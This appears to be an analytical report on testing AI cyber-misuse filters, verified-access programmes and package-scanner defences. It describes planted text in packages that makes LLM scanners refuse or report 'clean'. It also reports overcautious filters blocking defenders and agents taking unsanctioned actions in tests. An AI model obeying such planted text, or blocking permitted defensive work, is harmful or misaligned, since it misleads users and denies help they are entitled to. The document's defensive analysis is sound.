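When harmful requests are rare, weights on error rates also imply a much larger ratio between individual errors. In the base-rate example, one percentage point of the harmful requests is 10 requests, while one percentage point of the legitimate ones is 9,990. Weights of 0.4 on the missed-misuse rate and 0.1 on the false-block rate therefore treat one missed request as equal to about 4,000 false blocks, which few people who choose those weights are likely to intend.

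### Limit the gravest harms first

One alternative is to set a fixed limit on the worst harms and trade off only the rest. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 harmful requests are for help with something as serious as shutting down a hospital network, and the provider decides that the filter may let through at most 2 of them. The stricter setting lets through 1 on average and the looser setting lets through 3, which exceeds the limit.

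The limit also gives the provider a reason to look for a more precise filter. A split setting could use the strict threshold for subjects connected with grave harm and the loose one for everything else. If a tenth of legitimate requests touch those subjects, the averages are:

| Setting | Grave requests missed | Other harmful requests missed | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 1 | 49 | 4,995 |
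| Looser | 3 | 147 | 999 |
| Split | 1 | 147 | 1,399 |

The stricter and split settings both meet the limit, so the provider can compare them on cost. The split setting removes 3,596 false blocks but lets 98 more of the less serious requests through. It is the better choice if those requests cost less than about 37C each. In practice, false blocks would probably cluster in the dangerous subjects, so the saving would be smaller.

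A limit on grave harm implies how much other loss a provider will accept to prevent it. If each less serious request counts as a loss of 20C, moving from the looser setting to the stricter one adds a net loss of 2,036C and stops two grave requests, or about 1,000C for each one stopped. The split setting stops the same two at a loss of about 200C each. A provider should know these figures before it commits to a limit.

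It also has to show that the filter meets the limit, which takes more than 20 grave test prompts. Even if the filter caught all 20, it could still be missing as many as 14% of such requests. At that rate, it would miss nearly 3 of the 20 requests in the example, which is over the limit.

### Discard settings that lose on every risk

A tester can also plot every setting on a chart with one axis for each risk, then discard any setting that another equals or beats on every risk. Economists call the remaining settings Pareto-optimal. Suppose a rival filter catches 80% of harmful requests of both kinds and blocks 0.3% of legitimate ones. It would miss 200 harmful requests and wrongly block 2,997 legitimate ones. The looser setting is better on every risk, so the provider can reject the rival without knowing H or C.

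The tester can't use the chart to choose among the other three settings, because each is worse than another on at least one risk. The chart also becomes less useful as the tester adds risks. For example, if the rival filter delayed incident responders by 5 hours and the looser setting by 20, the rival would stay on the chart.

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol because it handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. If so, nobody has to weigh those two effects against each other. But the claim covers only those two measures. OpenAI also reports that its staff can learn less from Astra's written reasoning than from Sol's, so Astra is not better on every risk.

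### Report break-even values

Instead of a score, the tester can report the values of H at which the best choice changes. For the two original settings and no filter, using the simple costs H and C, they are:

| Cost of a missed harmful request | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.2C | No filter |
| From 1.2C to 40C | Looser setting |
| Above 40C | Stricter setting |

Someone who puts H at 60C and someone who puts it at 5,000C can both accept the stricter setting without settling their disagreement, because both estimates are above 40C. Debating H is worthwhile only if the estimates fall on different sides of 40C.

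The break-even itself is uncertain. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, Δf the fall in the false-block rate and Δc the fall in the share of harmful requests caught, the break-even between two settings is

H / C = (1 − h)Δf / (hΔc).

Suppose the tester measured the 10-point fall in detection on 200 harmful prompts, and all 20 prompts whose outcome changed went from detected to missed. The 95% interval would be about 6 to 14 points, so the break-even would be between 29C and 67C. The harmful share of requests, h, matters even more. If h is 1% instead of 0.1%, the break-even drops from 40C to 4C, so a report should give the break-even for several values of h.

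Break-even values are the best default for ordinary misuse because they show a decision-maker which estimate to argue about. A fixed limit is better when a harm's probability is uncertain by a factor of 100, because break-even values don't help there.

### What official guidance recommends

NIST, the American government's standards agency, defines risk in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. This is the idea behind expected cost. But NIST advises organisations to mitigate, transfer or avoid any risk above their tolerance, and to document the trade-offs they make among risks below it, rather than to add everything up. It also recommends minimum thresholds for approving a deployment, which is close to the method of setting a limit first.

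The agency lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so a provider and a hospital could both follow its advice and want different settings for the same model. It recommends filtering out several kinds of content, including false, illegal and violent material, but sets no limit on false blocks. It also recommends that customers test their fallback procedures, which may mean doing the work by hand, and ask vendors for contract terms on response times and critical support.

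In the same guidance, NIST wants organisations to record the risks they can't measure, explain why, and still include them when they assess marginal risk. By that standard, a provider that has never measured delays to incident responders shouldn't enter zero for them. NIST also points out that any claim of harm presumes a baseline, which supports measuring H against what an attacker could do without the hosted model.

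The guidance is voluntary and dates from July 2024. It deliberately leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems, so a risk tolerance based only on the evidence it cites would be out of date for a model like Astra. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency released a concept note in April 2026 for another volume, on critical infrastructure.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose AI models to meet their duties under the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. Providers that sign it commit to defining tiers of risk in advance, describing the safeguards each tier requires, and deciding whether to go ahead based on whether the risks are acceptable.

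The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the tiers include safety margins. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that a margin allows for gaps in the evaluations and weaknesses in the safeguards. In the hospital example, a provider with a limit of 2 grave requests might aim for an average of 1, which the stricter and split settings only just achieve.

One of the chapter's introductory principles gives weight to precaution when the data don't allow a complete assessment, while another encourages targeted methods, such as reducing biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, and accepts that this takes more technical effort. Together they favour the split setting over a strict one for every subject. But the principle on targeted methods explains the commitments and isn't one of them. A provider could probably meet its limits with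 a filter that blocks too much, because delaying a hospital security team doesn't fit easily into the code's idea of a systemic risk.

Britain's AISI deals with misuse safeguards specifically. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards.
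3. Gather evidence that they work, with help from outsiders.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a follow-up from the AI Security Institute, includes an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

Stating the requirement before testing is good practice, because a developer can't then adjust it to fit the results. But the institute's own sample requirement is that safeguards "must prevent" users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks, and no setting in the example meets that literally, since even the stricter one misses 50 requests. A usable requirement contains a number, such as "an attacker without specialist training completes no more than 1 in 100 grave tasks within 20 attempts". AISI's summary of its principles covers only misuse, so a tester should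 add a matching requirement for defenders, such as a maximum share of incident tasks that the filter may interrupt.

### The case for strict filters

OpenAI makes the most concrete case. It expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and it admits that they may block defensive work and even tasks that don't look related to cybersecurity. It argues that H is very large because of what Astra can do with the right tools and access, not that C is small. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. An exploit like that could work against a great many people, so a single missed request might do enormous damage.

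Timing strengthens this argument, because a provider can loosen a filter later but can't recall an exploit that an attacker already has. When H and C are both uncertain at launch, it makes sense to start with a strict filter and loosen it as evidence comes in. But some of defenders' losses are permanent too, since an attacker may find a flaw while the filter is still keeping defenders from looking for it.

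CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the counter-terrorism centre at West Point, the American military academy, argues more generally in an article about a benchmark for terrorist misuse that a model's abilities set the upper limit of the threat. Below that limit, the threat depends mostly on what the model agrees to do and for whom, and developers can test and improve these guardrails from one release to the next. The article also raises the question of whether anyone should release a model with dangerous abilities and no robust guardrails. On that view, no amount of convenience for legitimate users could outweigh some kinds of misuse.

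### The case for looser filters

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that hosted models were so far ahead of open-weight models a few months earlier that defenders could reasonably accept their restrictions. Since then, according to Talos, open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while the newest hosted models have become more restrictive. Attackers don't need a jailbreak, because they can choose a model that refuses less, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. In the formula, this means C has risen and H has fallen.

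Talos wants each organisation to control the safeguards on the models its security team uses; it isn't asking for models without safeguards. To support its claim about substitutes, it says that when providers banned state-sponsored attackers, the attackers moved to self-hosted models. The claim is plausible for the most capable attackers, but this example is little evidence about amateurs, who may give up after a block.

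Luta Security, Moussouris's company, argues that the danger comes from software flaws rather than the models that find them, and that a filter leaves the flaws in place while making them harder to find. It therefore objects to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and wants defenders to have broad access as quickly as possible. If Luta is right, the usual estimate of C is too low because it omits attacks that an earlier repair would have prevented. For instance, if one in 200 blocked security reviews leaves a flaw in place that later causes a loss of 2,000C, this adds an average of 10C per blocked review. The argument holds only if defenders would fix the flaws they found before attackers exploited them.

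The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says the export restrictions mainly slowed defenders, because attackers weren't waiting for the most advanced models. It adds that some defenders may lack the skill to combine several models into a replacement. A filter restricts much less than a ban, but those defenders would have trouble getting around it too.

### The estimates behind the disagreement

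Both sides could accept the threshold formula and still disagree, because they have different numbers in mind.

| Estimate | Case for strict filters | Case for looser filters | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much a hosted model adds to what attackers can get elsewhere | A lot, at least for the newest models | Little | The same harmful tasks on hosted and open-weight models |
| How many blocked attackers switch models | Few | Most | Records of what attackers did after a block |
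| What a block costs a defender | A short delay or a rewording | Hours during a live attack | Timed exercises with the filter on and off |
| Who acts first on a newly found flaw | Attackers | Defenders | Dates of discovery, repair and first attack |

The first estimate matters most because it can change H by a large factor. AISI's estimate of a 4-to-7-month gap in hacking ability predates Astra's release. The estimate also depends on the task, so Talos's argument is strongest for work that open-weight models already do well, such as explaining a known piece of malware, while OpenAI's is strongest for finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

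Blocking an explanation of known malware prevents little harm and can delay an incident responder by hours, so a threshold near 50% may be right. For a request to build a new browser exploit, 1% may still be too lenient. A single threshold for everything labelled "cybersecurity" will be wrong for at least one of these requests. The right threshold for a given task will also rise as open-weight models become able to do it, so a provider has to repeat the comparison whenever a better open-weight model comes out.

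## Change the deployment and test it again

A provider can set different thresholds for different users and topics, and customers can change their own systems so that a block does less damage. Each change brings a new risk, so the tester has to repeat the tests that would detect it.

### Verified access

With verified access, a provider checks who a user is and what they do, then relaxes some filters for them. The check gives the provider information that the text of a request lacks.

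Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a month that look like hacking, and 500 of them (5%) are harmful. If verified users send 60% of the legitimate requests but only 1% of the harmful ones, they send 5,705 requests, of which 5 (less than 0.1%) are harmful. Of the other 4,295 requests, 495 (11.5%) are harmful. The provider has a good reason to relax the filter for verified users, but also a reason to tighten it for everyone else, including defenders who can't or won't apply for verification.

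OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak Trusted Access. The table compares it with Anthropic's programme as of about the start of December 2026. It draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's overview. Details of OpenAI's identity checks come from Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, and the activities OpenAI blocks come from its May announcement, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

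| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Organisations and paying individuals for Defense Access; only organisations for the two higher tiers | Organisations and adult individuals for Blue; only organisations for Red |
| Incident response | Part of Defense Access | Part of Blue, but the newest models keep their standard safeguards |
| Target waiting time | Two days for Defense Access, two weeks for Red Team Access | None given |
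| Identity checks | Government photo ID, possibly a live selfie; registration details for a business | Government ID, other identity checks, and signals such as device health |
| Data retention | Required, with exemptions for some organisations | Approval does not include zero data retention |
| Still blocked or banned | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage, among others | Credential theft, stealth, persistence, malware deployment and attacks on third parties |

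The terms change often. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) included a target of seven business days for a decision and a warning that Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

The effect of an access tier also depends on the model. OpenAI's Blue tier relaxes safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but relaxing them on GPT-6.2 Astra requires the Red tier. A hospital's responders with Blue access would therefore still face the standard safeguards on the newer model.

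#### Could incident responders use the programmes in July 2026?

After the Hugging Face intrusion, commentators disagreed about whether leading providers offered responders a verified way around their filters. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that Diana Kelley, security chief at the AI security company Noma, thinks none did. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, from the technology services company WWT, tells defenders to apply to both programmes. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* says the programmes existed but covered only some models.

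The rules at the time mostly support PromptArmor. In mid-July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* invited anyone with a legitimate defensive purpose to apply and aimed for a decision within two business days. It didn't name incident response or cover Fable, one of the models that had blocked Hugging Face. In June, OpenAI listed malware analysis and threat hunting as suitable uses, also without naming incident response. OpenAI's enterprise terms, as they stood in August, specify that the ban on cyber abuse doesn't prohibit incident response.

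A responder could therefore apply, but neither programme advertised a faster route for emergencies. If Hugging Face had applied to Anthropic on Monday 13 July, the last day of the attack, Anthropic could have met its target time and still not decided until Wednesday. Kelley was right that responders had no verified route they could count on during an attack, though wrong if she meant that none existed. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the incident.

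#### Blocks after approval

Both companies acknowledge that approved users may still be blocked. In a September email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told a customer that work on command-and-control infrastructure (the servers from which an intruder directs malware) would stay blocked. Incident logs often contain traces of such servers, so a filter that misclassifies analysing them as building them would still block a responder. The approval also covered only the uses in the customer's application, so a team that mentions only penetration testing may not be cleared for incident response.

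PromptArmor says security teams have reported blocks even on models with relaxed safeguards, but gives no figures. Decisions on applications for access can also seem inconsistent. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher said they were rejected repeatedly after passing the identity check, although OpenAI had approved a teammate. A support representative replied that the process allowed no retries or appeals. One complaint can't show how common this is, and the researcher suspected a software bug.

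Some requests are still blocked after approval because nobody has turned the access on. OpenAI leaves it off by default, and a user or developer has to enable it for each request. On Anthropic's developer platform, an administrator has to assign it to a workspace. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 users for Red Team Access, all its workspaces lose access until the number falls, so adding people during an incident could lock out the whole team. Testers should record for each request whether access was active, and responders should rehearse adding a colleague.

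#### The privacy cost

Applicants have to share identity documents, but their requests may be more sensitive. Anthropic retains data from the programme to monitor for misuse, and by default its staff may review material that an automated check has flagged. As PromptArmor points out, incident data can contain credentials and customer information, so many organisations couldn't accept these terms.

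In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer who writes the blog techtipsy says Claude found a security flaw in his product, but a safeguard stopped the one-line repair. He objects to the ID check, the wait and the retention rule. Anthropic says ordinary repairs shouldn't need verified access, so the block looks like a mistake. His claim that applicants lose any exemption from data retention is too broad, because organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal use, though most small companies probably don't have one.

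The providers are working to reduce this drawback. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* excluded organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic now plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previews a system meant to find suspicious patterns across requests without letting staff see the content. Until these options are available, a response team can revoke stolen credentials and replace customers' names before uploading a log. A tester can check a sample of uploads for live passwords and personal data.

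#### What to retest

The main new risk is that someone steals a verified account. In the example above, if attackers sent 10% of the harmful requests through stolen accounts, the harmful share of verified users' requests would rise from under 0.1% to about 0.9%. This explains why OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey since September. Anthropic gave Defense Access users until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant login methods and stop using long-lived API keys.

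The tester should repeat the matched pairs of defensive and offensive requests with access off and on. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, the filter stops 85 defensive and 130 offensive requests with access off, and 25 defensive and 90 offensive requests with access on. Access would then give defenders 60 more answers and someone who stole the account 40 more.

The package scans also need repeating. Anthropic relaxes only its cyber safeguards and keeps its biology safeguards on in every tier. Attackers planted text about biological and nuclear weapons in the June packages, so verified access may not help a scanner that this text blocks.

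### Set thresholds by topic or user

Verified access sets different thresholds for different users. A provider can also vary thresholds by topic, as in the earlier example of a split setting, which was strict on subjects connected with grave harm and looser elsewhere. The numbers in that example were invented, so it showed only how much a provider might gain.

The new risk is that attackers will disguise grave requests as ordinary ones. In the split example, the strict threshold missed 5% of harmful requests and the loose one missed 15%, and the provider's limit was 2 misses in 20 grave requests. If the filter applies the strict threshold to all 20, it misses an average of 1. If attackers disguise half of them well enough to get the loose threshold, the average rises to 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, which is the provider's limit.

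To test this, experts can rewrite each high-severity prompt in the vocabulary of a topic that the filter restricts less, without changing what the prompt asks for. The tester should report the results separately for each topic and user group.

### Give partial answers

A model can do the low-risk part of a request instead of refusing all of it. OpenAI's May announcement describes a user who asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. With default access, the user may get only a notice that the chat was flagged, or the model may decline to write the exploit but offer a tool that checks for vulnerable versions, rules for finding attacks in logs, and repair instructions. With Trusted Access, the model writes the exploit.

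The partial answer is more useful to most defenders than the notice and gives an attacker little new help. But OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often partial answers are good enough. The model also can't give a partial answer if a filter stops the request first.

A partial answer can create a new problem if it is mistaken for a complete one. For example, a scanner might treat a general description of a file as a clean result. An attacker might also combine several partial answers to get the help that the model refused to give all at once.

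The tester should therefore repeat the defensive tasks, score whether each was completed, and separately count the unfinished tasks that the analyst or agent believed were done. The tester should also repeat the misuse tests on whole tasks.

### Redesign the package scanner

Cohen suggests putting clear markers around the suspicious file and telling the model that everything between them is material to analyse, not a request. This could help against planted text that tells the model to report the package as clean. The scanner should use a new random marker each time, because an attacker who knew the marker could write it into the file and make the file appear to end early.

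However, marking the file may not keep a filter from triggering because, as Cohen explains, a filter evaluates the whole input at once. The markers affect how the model interprets the text, but a classifier can still detect the weapons content. Cohen doesn't test the suggestion, so a scanner's developer should compare results with and without the markers.

Each defence addresses a different problem:

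| Planted text | Mark the file as data | Hold packages with no verdict | Use rules without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers a filter | Probably little help | Prevents installation | May detect the malware |
| Makes the model itself refuse | May help | Prevents installation | May detect the malware |
| Tells the model to answer "clean" | May help | No help | May detect the malware |

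The most reliable way to handle missing verdicts is to approve a package only if the model returns an explicit "clean" in an agreed format. Refusals, empty answers, errors and expired API keys then leave the package unresolved, and the scanner doesn't have to recognise each one. Cohen recommends sending unresolved files to conventional analysis, an isolated test environment or a person.

Holding packages can delay an urgent security update, and an attacker can flood the queue. If each review takes 20 minutes, the 35 reviews in the earlier example take about 12 hours, and the 1,035 reviews after a flood take 345 hours. If developers respond by releasing packages automatically after a time limit, the attacker can get in again. The tester should fill the queue and check that no package is released without review.

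Text addressed to a language model doesn't affect detectors that don't use one. Besides the suspicious installation script, Cohen's sample had two other signs that a simple rule could detect: a main file that decoded and ran a scrambled string, and an unexplained dependency on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Rules like these also flag some legitimate packages, so their false alarms need counting too.

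After any of these changes, the tester should repeat the 120-package comparison, with text that triggers refusals and with text that asks for a clean verdict.

Verified access is harder to use in a commercial scanner than in one a company uses internally, because both programmes are for internal use by default. Anthropic requires separate approval for each product or service offered to customers, while OpenAI refers companies with customer-facing products to a partner programme.

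### Keep a self-hosted fallback

Running an open-weight model on the organisation's own machines avoids provider blocks and keeps data in house, as Hugging Face found with GLM-5.2. Attackers can already download the same model, so a defender who uses it gives them nothing new. For incident response, this change is therefore the least likely to increase misuse.

Hugging Face and Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, both advise having the model ready in advance. Lee wrote for SANS, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This is sound advice because an application for verified access may take days and may fail.

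**Hardware.** GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. At one byte each, the parameters alone take up 744 GB of memory. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to 372 GB but may make the answers worse. Cisco Talos considers it unrealistic for most security teams to run top-tier models in house. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure disagreed, claiming that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers were enough. Together, the four have 512 GB of memory, so the compressed model would fit.

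A model that fits in memory can still be too slow. If each of the 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's log took 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), the log would be about 8.8 million tokens long. A machine would need about two and a half hours to process it once at 1,000 tokens a second, or about a day at 100. A smaller model or rented machines may be better. Techtipsy's author used GLM 5.3 through a European host, which avoided Anthropic's block but still sent data to another company.

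Some model file formats can run hidden code when a program loads them. Hive Security recommends safetensors, a format that can't run code. It also warns that attackers can register abandoned account names on Hugging Face and upload poisoned versions of trusted models. A team should save a checked copy of the exact version it tested rather than download the model again during an incident.

A self-hosted model also has no provider to watch for misuse or stop dangerous actions. The machine should have no route to the internet, and the model shouldn't have live credentials, because an attacker's log can contain instructions meant for any model that reads it. The organisation needs its own access controls and activity records, and a person should approve any action that changes a system.

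The team can replay a past incident twice a year, starting with the machines switched off. It should record how long the model takes to produce a correct finding and how many of the known facts it misses. If developers will also use the fallback for coding, the team should repeat the tests for invented packages and insecure code.

### Decide when to test again

Providers don't announce every change, so a retest plan needs both triggers and a regular check.

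| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New hosted model or version | The whole set, including matched filter-on and filter-off runs if the provider agrees |
| New filter, threshold or access tier | Matched defensive and offensive requests, package scans, agent tasks |
| New system prompt, tools or agent software | Agent tasks and defenders' requests |
| New scanner instructions or code | The 120-package comparison |
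| Better open-weight model released | Harmful tasks that the filter seemed to prevent, and the fallback exercise |
| No announced change | A fixed set of 100 legitimate prompts, every week |

The weekly set can detect only large changes. Suppose the filter normally blocks 5% of these prompts and the tester investigates whenever it blocks 11 or more. If the results are independent, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 1% of weeks. The check will detect a rise to 15% in a single week about 90% of the time. It will usually miss a rise to 7%, so the full tests are still necessary.

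### Log refusals in use

Tests cover only the requests that someone thought to include, so an organisation should also log these rates during normal work:

- requests stopped by a filter, and separately those refused by the model
- requests answered partially or by a fallback model
- requests stopped while verified access was active
- agent tasks interrupted, and tasks that failed as a result
- package scans with no verdict
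- time lost after a block, including whether an attack was in progress

Each rate needs its total number of requests, tasks or scans, broken down by team and type of work. Ten blocks in a week could be 1% of 1,000 requests or half of the incident team's 20. Someone should also read a sample of answered requests, because refusal logs miss vague answers. The log can expose data, so it should normally hold codes, times and request IDs, with the full text in a separate store that few people can open.

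### Put the results on one page

The form below uses invented results for a company that relies on a hosted model. Several lines reuse earlier examples.

| Risk | Configuration | Result | Uncertainty | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by users | Standard access, filter on and off | Filter stops 120 of 200 harmful tasks | Only 30 prevented if attackers switch to an open-weight model | Head of AI safety |
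| Defenders denied help | Verified access on | 25 of 200 defensive requests stopped | 95% interval: 9% to 18% | Head of incident response |
| Software supply-chain failure | Packages with no verdict held | 0 of 30 malicious packages installed | True rate could be nearly 10% | Head of software security |
| Unsanctioned actions by agents | Production prompt, filter on | 3 of 200 runs | 95% interval: 0.5% to 4% | Owner of the agent service |
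| Exposure of confidential data | Provider retains requests | 2 of 100 sampled uploads contained a live password | 95% interval: 0.6% to 7% | Privacy officer |

A real report should name people instead of listing job titles, and each person named needs the authority to change the configuration or stop using it. Every line also needs a test date, the exact model version and the change that would trigger a retest. If nobody has measured a risk, its line should read "not measured", because a blank or a zero could be mistaken for a good result.
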